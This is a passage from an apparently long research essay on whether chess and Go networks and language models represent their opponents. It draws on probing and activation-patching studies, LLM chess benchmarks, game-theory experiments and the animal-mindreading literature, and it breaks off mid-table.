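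Tseng and colleagues next alternated between training the victim and training the attacker for nine rounds. The final victim usually beat the attackers it had already met. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits. It won only 4% when the victim used 4,096 visits, so the defence had some effect. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, a design originally made for images. The resulting program lost 78% of its games to a retrained attacker.

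In all these tests, the victim began every game with the same network, no matter how many times it had just lost in the same way. Tseng and colleagues suggest trying defences that update the victim while an attacker is learning to exploit it. They also note that novices can easily be taught to defend against the ring.

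## What has been found inside chess networks about the other player?

KataGo predicts its opponent's next move but doesn't use that prediction when choosing its own. A chess network could likewise contain information about the other side that has no effect on its moves. Researchers therefore need to establish both what information a network contains and whether the network uses it.

### Probing and patching

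A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which outputs numbers called *activations*. To look for a particular fact in the activations, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the fact from them. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model on the text of 16 million Lichess games, then trained probes to identify what was on each square of the board. The best probes were right for 99.6% of squares in games that were not used to train the network or the probes. Since the network receives only a list of moves, it must compute where the pieces are.

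Probes on an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, were right for 74.7% of squares. A probe can do fairly well without much help from the network, partly because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. The gap between this figure and the trained network's shows that the network learned something.

Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A person's accent may reveal where he grew up without affecting what he decides to say. To test for use, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. Karvonen erased a piece from the network's internal board and left the text of the game alone. If the network uses that internal board to choose moves, its moves should then be legal on a board without the piece. After the change, 92% of them were, compared with about 41% without it. The illegal moves in the unchanged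 network were typically moves of the missing piece.

In a related test called *activation patching*, researchers run the network on two positions that differ in one detail, then copy part of the activations from the second run into the first. If the network's preferred move becomes much less probable, the replaced part held information that the network was using. If the move's probability changes only slightly, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places.

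### "Mine" and "theirs"

Karvonen's probes classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than white or black. He took this approach from Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied a network trained on Othello, a board game with black and white discs. Earlier researchers had failed to read the Othello board with simple linear probes. According to Karvonen, Nanda and colleagues succeeded and found that the network represented each square as mine, yours or empty.

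Karvonen's network predicts the moves of both players in turn, and the labels "mine" and "yours" show only whether a piece belongs to the side whose turn it is. A white knight is "mine" when White is about to move and "yours" one move later. The labels therefore don't mark a fixed player or colour, or distinguish oneself from an opponent. They serve the same purpose as the change of sign in negamax, which lets one routine serve both sides.

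Other chess networks are given this distinction in their input. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) explains that Lc0's input encodes pieces as "player color" and "opponent color" and rotates the board so that the side to move is always at the same end. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a network design that also flips the board in this way. Because a knight fork works equally well for White and Black, a network that sees the board this way needs to learn it only once.

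Monroe and colleagues also identified patterns of activity inside one of their networks and described the squares that triggered them most strongly. One pattern responds to an "enemy knight" pinned by the "active player's bishop". The researchers wrote these descriptions, which concern pieces and squares. The pattern would respond the same way to a position from a puzzle book, where nobody is playing the enemy side.

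### The reply in the middle of a line

Jenner and colleagues asked whether Lc0's policy network, used without search, represents moves that nobody has played yet. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a much smaller network did not. They count each side's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

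The researchers patched the activations for one square at a time. Patching the square where the third move would land, h4 in this puzzle, in the tenth layer lowered the probability of the correct first move by an amount that would turn 50% into 13%. Excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had altered, the most influential other square in each puzzle had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 37%. A probe identified the third move's landing square in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

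The opponent's move did not have the same importance, and Jenner and colleagues aren't sure why. The replies may have been so obvious that the network barely needed to represent them, since the researchers kept only puzzles in which even the smaller network gave the reply a probability of at least 50%. It may also be that hiding the opponent's best reply from the network doesn't make the first move look any worse. If the network lost track of the pawn capture on g6, the knight move might look even better. Patching measures how much less the network favors the correct move, so it could easily miss a reply that the network does take into account. Positions where a reply refutes a tempting move would make a fairer test.

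In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, so the first two moves land on the same square and patching it can't separate their effects. In the remaining puzzles, where the squares differ, the reply's square wasn't especially important.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to lines of five and seven moves. Patching the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. Patching that of the seventh had a small effect, and a probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on an untrained network. The second and fourth moves in each line are the opponent's. When one of them landed on a square that no other move in the line used, patching that square never had a significant direct effect.

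Cruz's probes, by contrast, identified both sides' moves in five-move lines with high accuracy. However, the opponent's fourth move was harder to identify than the player's fifth, although it comes sooner. Probes on an untrained network also did noticeably better on the first two moves than on later ones, so some of the success with the second move may not come from anything the network learned. The network contains information about the opponent's replies, but the evidence that it uses this information is weaker than the evidence that it uses information about the player's own later moves.

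The opponent's reply may still matter indirectly, because the network apparently processes a line differently depending on where the opponent moves. In three-move lines, the third move's square had the strongest effect when the opponent had just captured on the first move's square, a weaker effect when all three moves landed on different squares, and the weakest when the player recaptured on the square of the reply. The network could have learned this as a set of common patterns, such as a sacrifice followed by a capture and then an attack elsewhere. Cruz accepts that the experiments can't show whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

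Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles in which the network did not clearly prefer one of two first moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more probable, so the network seems to compare the two lines. But these lines began with different moves by the player. Cruz selected positions where the network was at least 70% confident of the opponent's reply to each first move, and so did not test whether it considers several replies to the same move.

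All these tests used a version of the network that Jenner and colleagues had adjusted to work from a single position, with no record of how either side had played. Anything the network represented about the reply therefore concerned what any player could do in that position, so it was reply calculation done inside a network instead of in a search tree.

### Solutions the network doesn't play

A network can even represent a winning line and then choose a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same Lc0 network would choose if its calculation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. They repeated the earlier tests on 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and found that the network still represented the future moves of the correct line.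 Patching those moves still had an effect, though a somewhat smaller one.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues found that the later layers increasingly favoured safety over aggression. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

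The network chose the quiet move because of a preference for safety that it learned in training. It had no information about its opponent, although a spectator might think it had moved out of respect for a dangerous one. The result is also a reason for caution about probes, because even when a probe finds the opponent's reply in the activations, the network may have chosen its move for some other reason.

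### Estimating how strong a player is

Unlike the network in the look-ahead experiments, Karvonen's network receives all the moves of the game so far and could therefore learn something about the people who made them. The game text doesn't include the players' ratings, but a network that has to predict human moves will do better if it can tell strong players from weak ones.

Karvonen trained a probe to tell from the network's activations between turns 25 and 35 whether White was rated below 1550 or above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. For a smaller network with half as many layers, the figures were 88.6% and 70.2%. Leaving out players between those two ratings made the task easier, since most games in the data fell between 1550 and 1900. The network does contain an estimate of skill, but it is coarse, as a probe trained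 to estimate White's actual rating had an average error of 150 points, against 215 with an untrained network.

To find out whether the network uses this estimate, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players. He could then add this "skill vector" to the network's activations or subtract it from them. The larger network normally scored 69.6% against Stockfish's weakest setting. Subtracting the vector reduced the score to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only to 72.3%.

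Adding the vector helped much more when each game began with 20 random moves, raising the network's score from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that, after a series of terrible moves, the network predicts the kind of move a weak player would make. The skill probe's results support this explanation, since it classified 99.4% of 4,000 games with random openings as games by low-rated players.

A random generator, not a low-rated player, had made those opening moves for both sides. "Low" was a reasonable output, since the probe's only options were "low" and "high", but it suggests that the network represents how good the moves have been, whatever produced them.

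The probe also concerns White's skill, and White may be the side the network is playing. In that case, a low estimate makes the network itself play worse. Karvonen's experiment shows that changing the skill estimate changes how well the network plays, but not that the network plays differently because it has detected a weak opponent. The network may not need a separate estimate for each side, since chess websites usually pair players of similar strength and a single estimate for the whole game would often work almost as well.

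### Networks that receive both ratings

Maia-2 and Maia-3 don't need to estimate the players' strength, because they receive both ratings as inputs. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It takes one band for the player to move and one for the opponent. Maia-3, which uses the Chessformer design, turns each rating *k* into a list of numbers by mixing two lists that it learned in training:

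*e*(*k*) = γ × *e*(weak) + (1 − γ) × *e*(strong), where γ = (5000 − *k*)/5000

A rating of 1500 gives a mixture of 70% weak and 30% strong. The network attaches both players' mixtures to its description of every square. Monroe and colleagues report that the largest version of Maia-3 correctly predicts 57.1% of moves in a large set of human games, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. Unlike the odds networks, which associate human play with one colour, the Maia networks can associate a different strength with each player.

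The second rating gives a network information about the opponent. People may play differently against someone much stronger, for instance by exchanging pieces in the hope of a draw, and Maia-3 could learn this from its training games. To test whether it has, a researcher would need to change the opponent's rating while keeping the position and the first player's rating the same.

Monroe and colleagues break down Maia-3's accuracy by the ratings of both players. This shows how predictable moves are in games between, say, a 1200 player and an 1800 player, but not how the prediction for a given position changes when the opponent gets stronger. Two studies of the networks' internals don't separate the two players' ratings. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, always gave both players in Maia-2 the same rating. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention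 Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, treats skill in Maia-3 as a single setting and doesn't specify how he set the opponent's rating.

Maia-3 also receives the seven positions before the current one. Monroe and colleagues tested how much this history helps a smaller version of the network. Its accuracy was 54.0% with the current position alone and 55.4% when the seven earlier positions were added, and the improvement was greatest for weak players. Monroe and colleagues suggest that the history provides information about the player. It could also reveal a plan the player has already started, or draw attention to the opponent's latest threat.

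Giving the network 31 earlier positions brought no further improvement. A longer history ought to help if the network were gradually building a picture of each player, but the ratings already supply much of what that picture would contain. The network has no information about the clock, and its developers excluded moves made under time pressure from training and testing, so it can't predict that a player will overlook more with ten seconds left.

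### Playing like a beginner

An opponent model should represent what the other player can't see. Maia-2 can imitate a beginner who overlooks a threat, which raises the question of how the network represents that threat, if it does at all.

Jiao and colleagues collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones. They trained probes for 172 chess concepts, including threats to particular pieces and the safety of the king. Average accuracy was about 96%, and for a typical concept it varied by only about half a percentage point across the 11 rating settings, so the network still contains information about threats when it plays like a beginner. Probes trained at one setting also worked well at the others.

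The researchers then retrained only the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into move probabilities. They trained a separate version for each concept, with the best move as the correct answer at every rating. On new positions, the network's accuracy at finding the best move rose from 14.4% to 82.8% in the lowest rating band, below 1200, but rose only from 89.4% to 91.2% at the top of the range.

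The activations for a low-rated player must therefore contain most of what the network needs to find the best move. However, the original network doesn't necessarily weaken its moves in the output layer. Jiao and colleagues point out that the ratings enter the network earlier and that all players share the same output layer.

Litman found that the rating affects the earlier layers of Maia-3. The network has 128 attention heads, which pass information between squares. He disabled them one at a time and measured how much each mattered for a given move. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the heads that mattered for forks were on average 0.52 to 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network, depending on the forking piece. The shifts were smaller for quiet moves and blunders. He compares this with evidence that stronger human players plan further ahead. But the shift was about the same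 for checkmates in one, two and three moves, so using deeper layers need not mean planning more moves ahead.

Jiao and colleagues probed Maia-2 only for facts about the board, so their results don't show whether it represents a beginner's ignorance of a threat. The network itself still has the information about the threat, but that doesn't rule out its representing the beginner's ignorance too. A teacher who predicts that a pupil will miss a fork has to see the fork herself, while also recognizing that the pupil hasn't seen it. Maia-2 may simply give forks less weight when the rating is low, which would be enough to produce the same moves without representing what anyone has noticed.

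### A rating or a player?

A rating estimate in a chess network could help predict how well a player will do without representing what the player is trying to do in a particular position. Maia-3 makes more detailed predictions, such as which mistake a 1200 player is likely to make in a given position, but it could still do so from statistics about positions and ratings. In Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's terms, that would be a subintentional model, which predicts actions but includes no reasons for them.

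The opposite view has some merit, because Karvonen's network estimates skill, a lasting property of a player, from earlier moves and uses the estimate to predict later ones. People begin to form an opinion of an opponent in the same way. The mistake about random openings doesn't count heavily against the network, since a person playing a random generator online might also think he was facing a beginner.

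On this evidence, though, the estimates are better described as summaries of move quality than as representations of an agent. None of these experiments shows a network representing what a player wants, or predicting different moves because the player's aims have changed. A hidden property can be estimated without representing an agent, since the concert organiser could revise her weather models in the same way without treating the weather as one.

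The difference would matter with the father who loses on purpose to keep his daughter interested. His moves look like a beginner's, so the network's estimate of his skill will be low, and it will predict more mistakes. Someone who understood why he was playing badly would expect the mistakes to stop as soon as his daughter asked him to play properly.

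## Do language models treat the other side of the board as someone?

A user can tell a language model that a father is losing to his daughter on purpose, a fact that a chess network has no input for. If the user then asks what will happen when the daughter tells him to play properly, the model will probably answer that his mistakes will stop. During a game, it can also write "my opponent wants to trade queens". No other kind of chess program produces statements like these, and they look like direct evidence that the model represents an opponent.

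Language models learn from text in which people often write about opponents, including tournament reports, annotated games and novels. After a description of a chess game, a remark about the opponent is a likely continuation whether or not anyone is playing. If a user tells a model that it is playing Black against Anna, but a script picks White's moves, the model can still explain what Anna is planning. It could write much the same about a game from 1900 if the user asked it to comment as Black.

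A language model also has no side of its own, since it can continue a game record with a move for either colour. The surrounding program decides which moves count as the model's. A model can still play one colour much better than the other. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), a paper on training language models to play chess, reports that Karvonen's network had a rating of about 2000 as White but lost every game as Black.

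In some systems, the words and the quality of the moves come from different parts. Queen, a small language model that Princeton researchers released in October 2026, chooses a move and explains it in words. It contains a network taken from Lc0. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports a rating of 2697 for the whole system. Without the Lc0 network, the rating was 514 and the language model lost all 32 of its games. If Queen explained what its opponent was hoping for, the chess judgement behind the explanation would come mostly from a network that processes only the board.

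Researchers can also train a model to make statements about its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes two ways of training a small language model on the same repeated games. One taught the model only which action to choose, while the other also taught it to name the opponent's type of strategy and next action. Such statements are better evidence than passing remarks because researchers can check them against the strategy the opponent used. They would still have to show that the model's choice of action depended on what it said about the opponent.

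### How well current models play

chessbenchllm, an independent benchmark, has language models play against chess engines and each other. Its ratings approximate those for slow games on Lichess. Before each move, a model receives the position, the moves so far, the opponent's last move and its own earlier reasoning. A model that answers with an illegal move gets one more try, and a second illegal move loses the game. chessbenchllm's ranking in November 2026 included these results, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets:

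| Player | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545 to 1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
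| Random mover | 400 (fixed) | – | 2,003 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |

The best models now play like strong club players, though most have played too few games for a precise rating. Their strength depends heavily on how much they reason before answering. Gemini 3 Flash was rated 328 with minimal reasoning and 1866 with medium reasoning.

GPT-4, from 2023, ranks below a program that picks legal moves at random. About 13% of its first attempts were illegal. If its second attempts failed as often, it would forfeit about half its games within 40 moves. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from the same year, plays much better, and does so without reasoning before it moves. OpenAI built it to complete text rather than hold a conversation, which suits game records. Its rating is close to that of the weakest Maia network, so a model can reach this level without writing anything about an opponent.

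Language models have also progressed rapidly in public competitions. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, started Game Arena with Google DeepMind in 2025. OpenAI's o3 won the first chess exhibition that August, a knockout between eight models. The models received only text and had no tools, according to the chess news site Chessdom. Because the exhibition was a knockout, Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* promised a separate ranking based on many games between every pair of models. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led the chess ranking by February 2026, according to Kelly's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026).

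Kelly adds that these models' written reasoning uses ideas such as piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety. All three are features of a position that someone solving a newspaper chess puzzle would also consider. Game Arena has since added poker, where Kelly says a model has to infer its opponents' hands and adapt to their playing styles.

Figures from different benchmarks are hard to compare. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gave the best model it tested a rating of 758, on a scale based on a different website. In one *ChessArena* (2025) test, 47.3% of o3's answers were legal moves. Nearly all the failures were answers in the wrong format, and 1.6% were illegal moves. *ChessBench* (2026), which names the language model Claude as its author, gives Claude Opus a legal-move rate of 8%, or 73% when the model could choose from a list of legal moves. chessbenchllm's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is about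 98%.

These benchmarks measure how good the moves are. In chessbenchllm, a model isn't told who it is playing, so it can tell a Maia network from the random mover only by their moves. A model could notice that its opponent keeps leaving pieces undefended and write this down, which could affect its later moves because it receives its earlier reasoning. A rating can't show whether this happens. However, chessbenchllm predicts that the models would do worse against humans, who would adapt by finding and exploiting the models' systematic weaknesses.

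### The same game against humans and AIs

Researchers can test whether a description of the opponent affects a model's choices by changing the description and keeping the game the same. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) does this with a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, their average will be about 50, so the best guess is about 33. If they all guess 33, the best guess is 22, and if they all guess 22, it is about 15. Repeating this reasoning eventually leads to 0, the equilibrium. A good guess therefore depends on how many steps of this reasoning the other players are likely to take.

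Kim asked 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to guess a number in a game. The three versions of the request differed only in the opponents, who were "humans", "other AI models" or "AI models like you". Each model answered each version 50 times, for 4,200 answers in total. Kim concluded that 21 of the models distinguished between opponents. Those models typically guessed 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI.

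The models' guesses averaged 15.6 points lower against other AIs than against humans. This drop was 2.58 times its standard deviation across models, which is a very large effect. Adding "like you" to the description of the AIs lowered the guess by only another 1.15 points on average (0.65 standard deviations), and 13 of the 21 models had the same median guess with or without those words. Against humans, other AIs and AIs "like you", GPT-5's median guesses were 21.8, 0 and 0, and Claude Opus 4.1's were 19, 8 and 7.75. GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 50 in all three cases.

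Kim interprets these results as evidence of self-awareness and of a belief that AIs are more rational than humans. But the models were only imagining a game. Nobody else made a guess, no model learned a result, and nothing could contradict the prompt's description. Kim also warns that the findings may depend on the wording of the prompts. The results section calls the AI opponents "advanced", but that word doesn't appear in the printed prompts. If the models saw it, they had a strong hint about their opponents before they guessed.

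Kim's data also allow a rough check on how well the models predicted other AIs. When the 28 models thought they were playing other AI models, their guesses averaged 8.6. The best guess in a game between them would therefore have been about 5.7, yet almost half the models had a median guess of 0. The older models may raise the average, and a model doesn't know whether it is playing them. But the best guess would still have been 3.3 without the seven models that Kim classed as failing to distinguish between opponents.

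### Opponent model, association or imitation?

A model that guesses 20 against humans and 0 against AIs may be representing the players it faces and predicting what they will do. It could also have learned to associate "humans" with a number around 20 and "AI" with the equilibrium, 0, without predicting anyone's guess. Kim notes that people in experiments typically guess between 22 and 33, and papers about these experiments are probably in the training data. Texts about AI often contain words like "rational" and "optimal", which could link "AI" to the equilibrium.

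Another possibility is that the model is imitating what a person would write about playing against humans or AIs, including any stereotypes. Language models can reproduce human behaviour in games. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025) reports that models matched the overall pattern of human choices even though the prompts didn't ask them to play particular people.

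In Kim's experiment, an opponent model, an association and imitation could all lead to the same guesses. They would lead to different guesses if the label were false and the game continued. Suppose a researcher tells a model that it is playing nine humans, but a script guesses 0 for all nine in every round. The model guesses 20 in the first round, so the average is 2 and the winning number would have been 1.3. The model then sees everyone's guesses and plays again.

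If the model represents these particular players, it should soon guess 0, because they have guessed 0 every time and the label gives it no reason to expect anything else. If it relies on an association with "humans", it should keep guessing about 20, and its guess should fall if the researcher replaces "humans" with "AI models" halfway through, even though the nine players are behaving as before.

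A model that imitates people should lower its guess about as quickly as people do in the accounts it learned from. It might also remark that these humans are unusually rational. This behavior is harder to distinguish from an opponent model, because people also revise their opinions of opponents, and a good imitation will include those revisions. The most informative tests would use cases where people make predictable mistakes in responding to the evidence, since an imitator should make the same ones.

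Like the brain-scanning experiments with human subjects, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) used false labels. Each participant bargained with two others, each labelled "Human" or "AI" on the screen, though every player was human. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had doubted the "AI" labels. Researchers could ask a language model the same question and also check whether its choices changed when its answer did.

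If a language model chooses differently when its opponent's label changes, the difference may have nothing to do with the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested language models in a simulated race to develop AI. One version of the prompt added an explanation of what each combination of choices would mean for the model in the current round. The rules and payoffs were the same, but the models' choices differed, mostly in the later rounds. An experiment that changes the opponent's label therefore also needs a comparison in which the wording changes but the description of the opponent doesn't.

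### When the other player's choices are visible

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 and four other models that are now several years old on games in which the models could see what the other player had done. In one game, the two players score only if they choose the same option. One option gives GPT-4 10 points and its partner 7, and the other gives GPT-4 7 points and its partner 10.

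GPT-4 played ten rounds with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people often do in this game. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time and earned 50 points, whereas alternating with the program would have earned it 85.

When Akata and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next choice, it did so correctly from the fifth round onwards, so it had not simply missed the pattern. When they had it observe the same game as an outsider, it predicted correctly from the third round. When they asked it to predict the other player's choice before making its own, it began to alternate from the fifth round.

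Unlike KataGo, GPT-4 used its prediction of the other player's choice, but only after writing the prediction down. The prediction can't have come from a label such as "human" or "AI", because it tracked the program's choices. But it didn't require much understanding of the other player, since continuing an alternating sequence of two letters is easy for a language model. Nothing in the result suggests that GPT-4 represented what the program wanted or knew.

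The same change in the instructions affected games with people. Akata and colleagues had 195 participants play GPT-4 without telling them whether their partner was a person or a program. When GPT-4 predicted first, participants scored 0.74 higher on average in the coordination game (95% interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, the difference was only 0.10 and could easily have been due to chance. Participants were also more likely to think their partner was human when GPT-4 predicted first.

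In another test, researchers varied what they told GPT-4 about its partner in the prisoner's dilemma. The partner was a program that betrayed GPT-4 once and cooperated in every other round. Normally, GPT-4 never cooperated again after the betrayal. When the researchers described the program's strategy exactly, GPT-4 betrayed it in every round. When they said that the other player could make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again.

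Betraying a partner who always cooperates earns 10 points a round, and cooperating earns 8. The exact description therefore led GPT-4 to maximise its own score, while the remark about mistakes led it to give up points. People also become more forgiving when they hear that other players make mistakes, so GPT-4 may have been imitating them. The remark may instead have made it care more about the joint score, and GPT-4's choices alone can't show which explanation is right.

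Akata and colleagues asked for answers of a single token, the unit of text a language model produces at each step, so GPT-4 normally had no room to reason. Many current models write out their reasoning first and might predict the other player without being asked. But newer work finds a gap between what models infer about an opponent and what they do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compared the models' statements about an opponent with what probes read from their activations. The models' choices depended partly on the letters that stood for the actions. This bias was much smaller when the researchers put the models' internal beliefs about the opponent's strategy into the prompt in words.

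Language models also have difficulty when an opponent changes strategy. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) replaced one simple strategy with another partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models recognised the change but adapted less well than people did. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared models with 411 people at repeated rock–paper–scissors, with 300 rounds against each of 15 programs. A player can win this game consistently only by finding patterns in the opponent's choices.

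### Telling a chess model who is playing

Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment in chess, in which a current language model faces the same position several times and only the description of its opponent changes. *ChessGPT* (2023) came closest. It prompted language models to choose a move based on their own rating and their opponent's, and different ratings had little effect on the results. Because the prompts included both ratings, even a large effect might have come from the model's own rating. The models were also much weaker than current ones.

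*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which receives both players' ratings before the first move. Allie is built like a language model, but its vocabulary consists of chess moves and special symbols for ratings. A user can tell it that the opponent is rated 1200, but not that he is tired or losing on purpose.

An experiment in chess would need positions in which the best move depends on the opponent, such as a choice between a safe move A and a risky move B. A model should play B if it is told that its opponent is a beginner, and A if it is told that its opponent is a grandmaster. If the supposed beginner then finds one difficult refutation after another, a model that represents this player should switch to A, while one that relies on the word "beginner" should continue with B. A model that imitates people might write that the beginner is playing surprisingly well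 and still play B.

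## What evidence would separate a represented opponent from move generation?

Suppose a language model switches from the risky move B to the safe move A after a supposed beginner finds several difficult refutations. It may have revised its estimate of that player, or it may have learned a rule that concerns only moves, such as "after three strong replies, stop taking risks". Psychologists have argued about this kind of ambiguity since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees understand that others have thoughts and wishes.

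### The logical problem

Much of the dispute concerns an experiment that Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2001. Two chimpanzees waited on opposite sides of a room while an experimenter hid food between them. The lower-ranking one could see where the food went and got a head start. It was more willing to go for the food when the dominant one had not seen where it was hidden. In another version, one dominant chimpanzee watched the experimenter hide the food, and then a different one took its place. The lower-ranking chimpanzee again did better, as if it understood that the newcomer didn't know where the food was.

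Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, offer another explanation. The chimpanzee may have learned that rivals who were present and facing the food tend to go after it, and that absent rivals tend not to. An animal that reasons about knowledge needs this generalisation too, because it can only work out what a rival knows from where the rival was and which way it was facing. Povinelli and Vonk argue that better controls won't help and that "control will chase control with no end in sight", because each one gives the animal another observable difference to use.

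The philosopher Robert Lurz calls this the *logical problem*. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Mindreading Animals*, a review of his book, three philosophers had already raised it in their comments on Premack and Woodruff's paper. Halina (2015), in *There Is No Special Problem of Mindreading in Nonhuman Animals*, sets out the two explanations as chains:

- situation → mental state → behaviour
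- situation → behaviour

Anyone who can predict a rival's behaviour by inferring her mental state also has enough information to predict it from how players usually behave in similar situations. In chess, the prediction that a player will castle could rest on "she hasn't noticed the knight" or on "players at this level castle in positions like this".

The second chain looks simpler. In the philosopher Elliott Sober's comparison, described in *Snipping or Editing?*, the explanation that involves minds puts two steps between the rival's behaviour and the chimpanzee's response, while the other puts only one. But when there are many cues, the explanation that involves minds can need fewer links. Heyes (2014), in *Animal mindreading*, discusses a diagram by the psychologist Andrew Whiten with three signs that a rival knows where the food is and three ways to respond. Direct rules would need nine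 links, one from each sign to each response. With "the rival knows" in the middle, six are enough. Whiten therefore proposed testing whether a new sign produces the same responses as familiar ones. Heyes replies that the new sign may just resemble an old one.

### Criticisms and replies

Heyes has criticised these experiments for decades, and concluded in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* (1998) that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the question. One example is a 1990 study in which two chimpanzees learned to trust a person who had been in the room when food was hidden, rather than one who came in later. In the next test, both people stayed in the room, but one had a bag over his head. The chimpanzees favoured the person without the bag over 30 trials, but they chose at chance in the first five, so they may have learned a rule about bags during the test.

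In another example, adults counting the dots in a picture of a room are slower when a figure in the picture faces only some of the dots. This suggests that they can't help registering what the figure sees, but Heyes points out that an arrow in place of the figure slows them just as much. She recommends repeating such experiments with inanimate objects, and with species that nobody expects to read minds.

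Povinelli and Vonk propose a test in which a chimpanzee puts on a red bucket and finds itself in the dark, then puts on a blue one and can see through it. Later, it meets two people wearing the buckets, though it has never seen anyone wear them before. If it begs from the person in the blue bucket, it has apparently worked out from its own experience that this person can see. Lurz objects that the animal might think only about which bucket is opaque. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, agrees that Povinelli and Vonk's own criticism defeats their test. Povinelli has since become more pessimistic and considers the current approaches "doomed to failure".

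Halina replies that the logical problem isn't special to animals. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out that scientists could replace any theory about something unobservable with direct links between the observations it connects, yet they don't abandon their theories for that reason. The remedy is to compare many experiments. Chimpanzees treat a rival as unable to see food when the rival faces away, when its eyes are closed, and when a barrier blocks its view. These situations look different, but in all of them the rival can't see the food. Call and Tomasello (2008) likewise accept that a rule about behaviour can explain almost any single experiment, but think such rules explain a series of unfamiliar experiments less easily.

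Halina's reply is persuasive if somebody has looked for a simpler common cue, and Lurz thinks he has found one in an unobstructed line of gaze. This suggests that researchers testing a chess program should state the rival rule before each test and choose a test where that rule predicts different behavior than a represented opponent would. Unlike psychologists, they can restart a program from exactly the same state, give two copies different experiences, and change the numbers inside one of them. They can also follow Heyes's advice by running every test on a standard minimax engine, since any test that the engine passes is faulty.

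### A weak controller and a strong one

The six tests below are ordered by how much they rule out, starting with the least. The first checks whether a program plays differently against different controllers. The program plays several games against a weak controller and keeps a record of them. It then faces 200 new positions against that controller, each offering a safe move like A and a risky one like B. A fresh copy of the program does the same against a strong controller, using the same 200 positions. Only the program's first move in each position counts, because the positions begin to differ once the controller replies. If the program represents the controller it faces, it should choose the risky move more often against the weak one.

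Suppose the program plays the risky move in 62% of positions against the weak controller and 35% against the strong one. These figures are invented. The difference is 0.27, and its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.35 × 0.65/200) ≈ 0.05

The difference is more than five times its standard error, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.36. The formula treats the two sets of choices as independent, but both sets come from the same positions, so the researcher can also compare the choices position by position. If the program took the risk against both controllers in 60 positions, only against the weak one in 64 and only against the strong one in 10, the standard error falls to about 0.04.

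The result shows that something other than the position affected the program's choices. If the board program also sent the controllers' ratings, say 1200 and 2600, the program could have produced this result by following a single rule, such as taking risks when the opponent's rating is low. A program with this rule could ignore every move its opponent made. The network in *Maia-2* (2024) predicts moves from only the position and both players' ratings, so if an opponent rated 1200 played like a grandmaster, it would still predict moves for a game against a 1200 player. Kim's guessing game changed only the words for the opponents, so it could not have excluded such a rule either.

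The control is to swap the labels in half of the tests. The results might then be as follows, with 200 positions for each combination:

| Risky moves | Weak controller | Strong controller |
|---|---|---|
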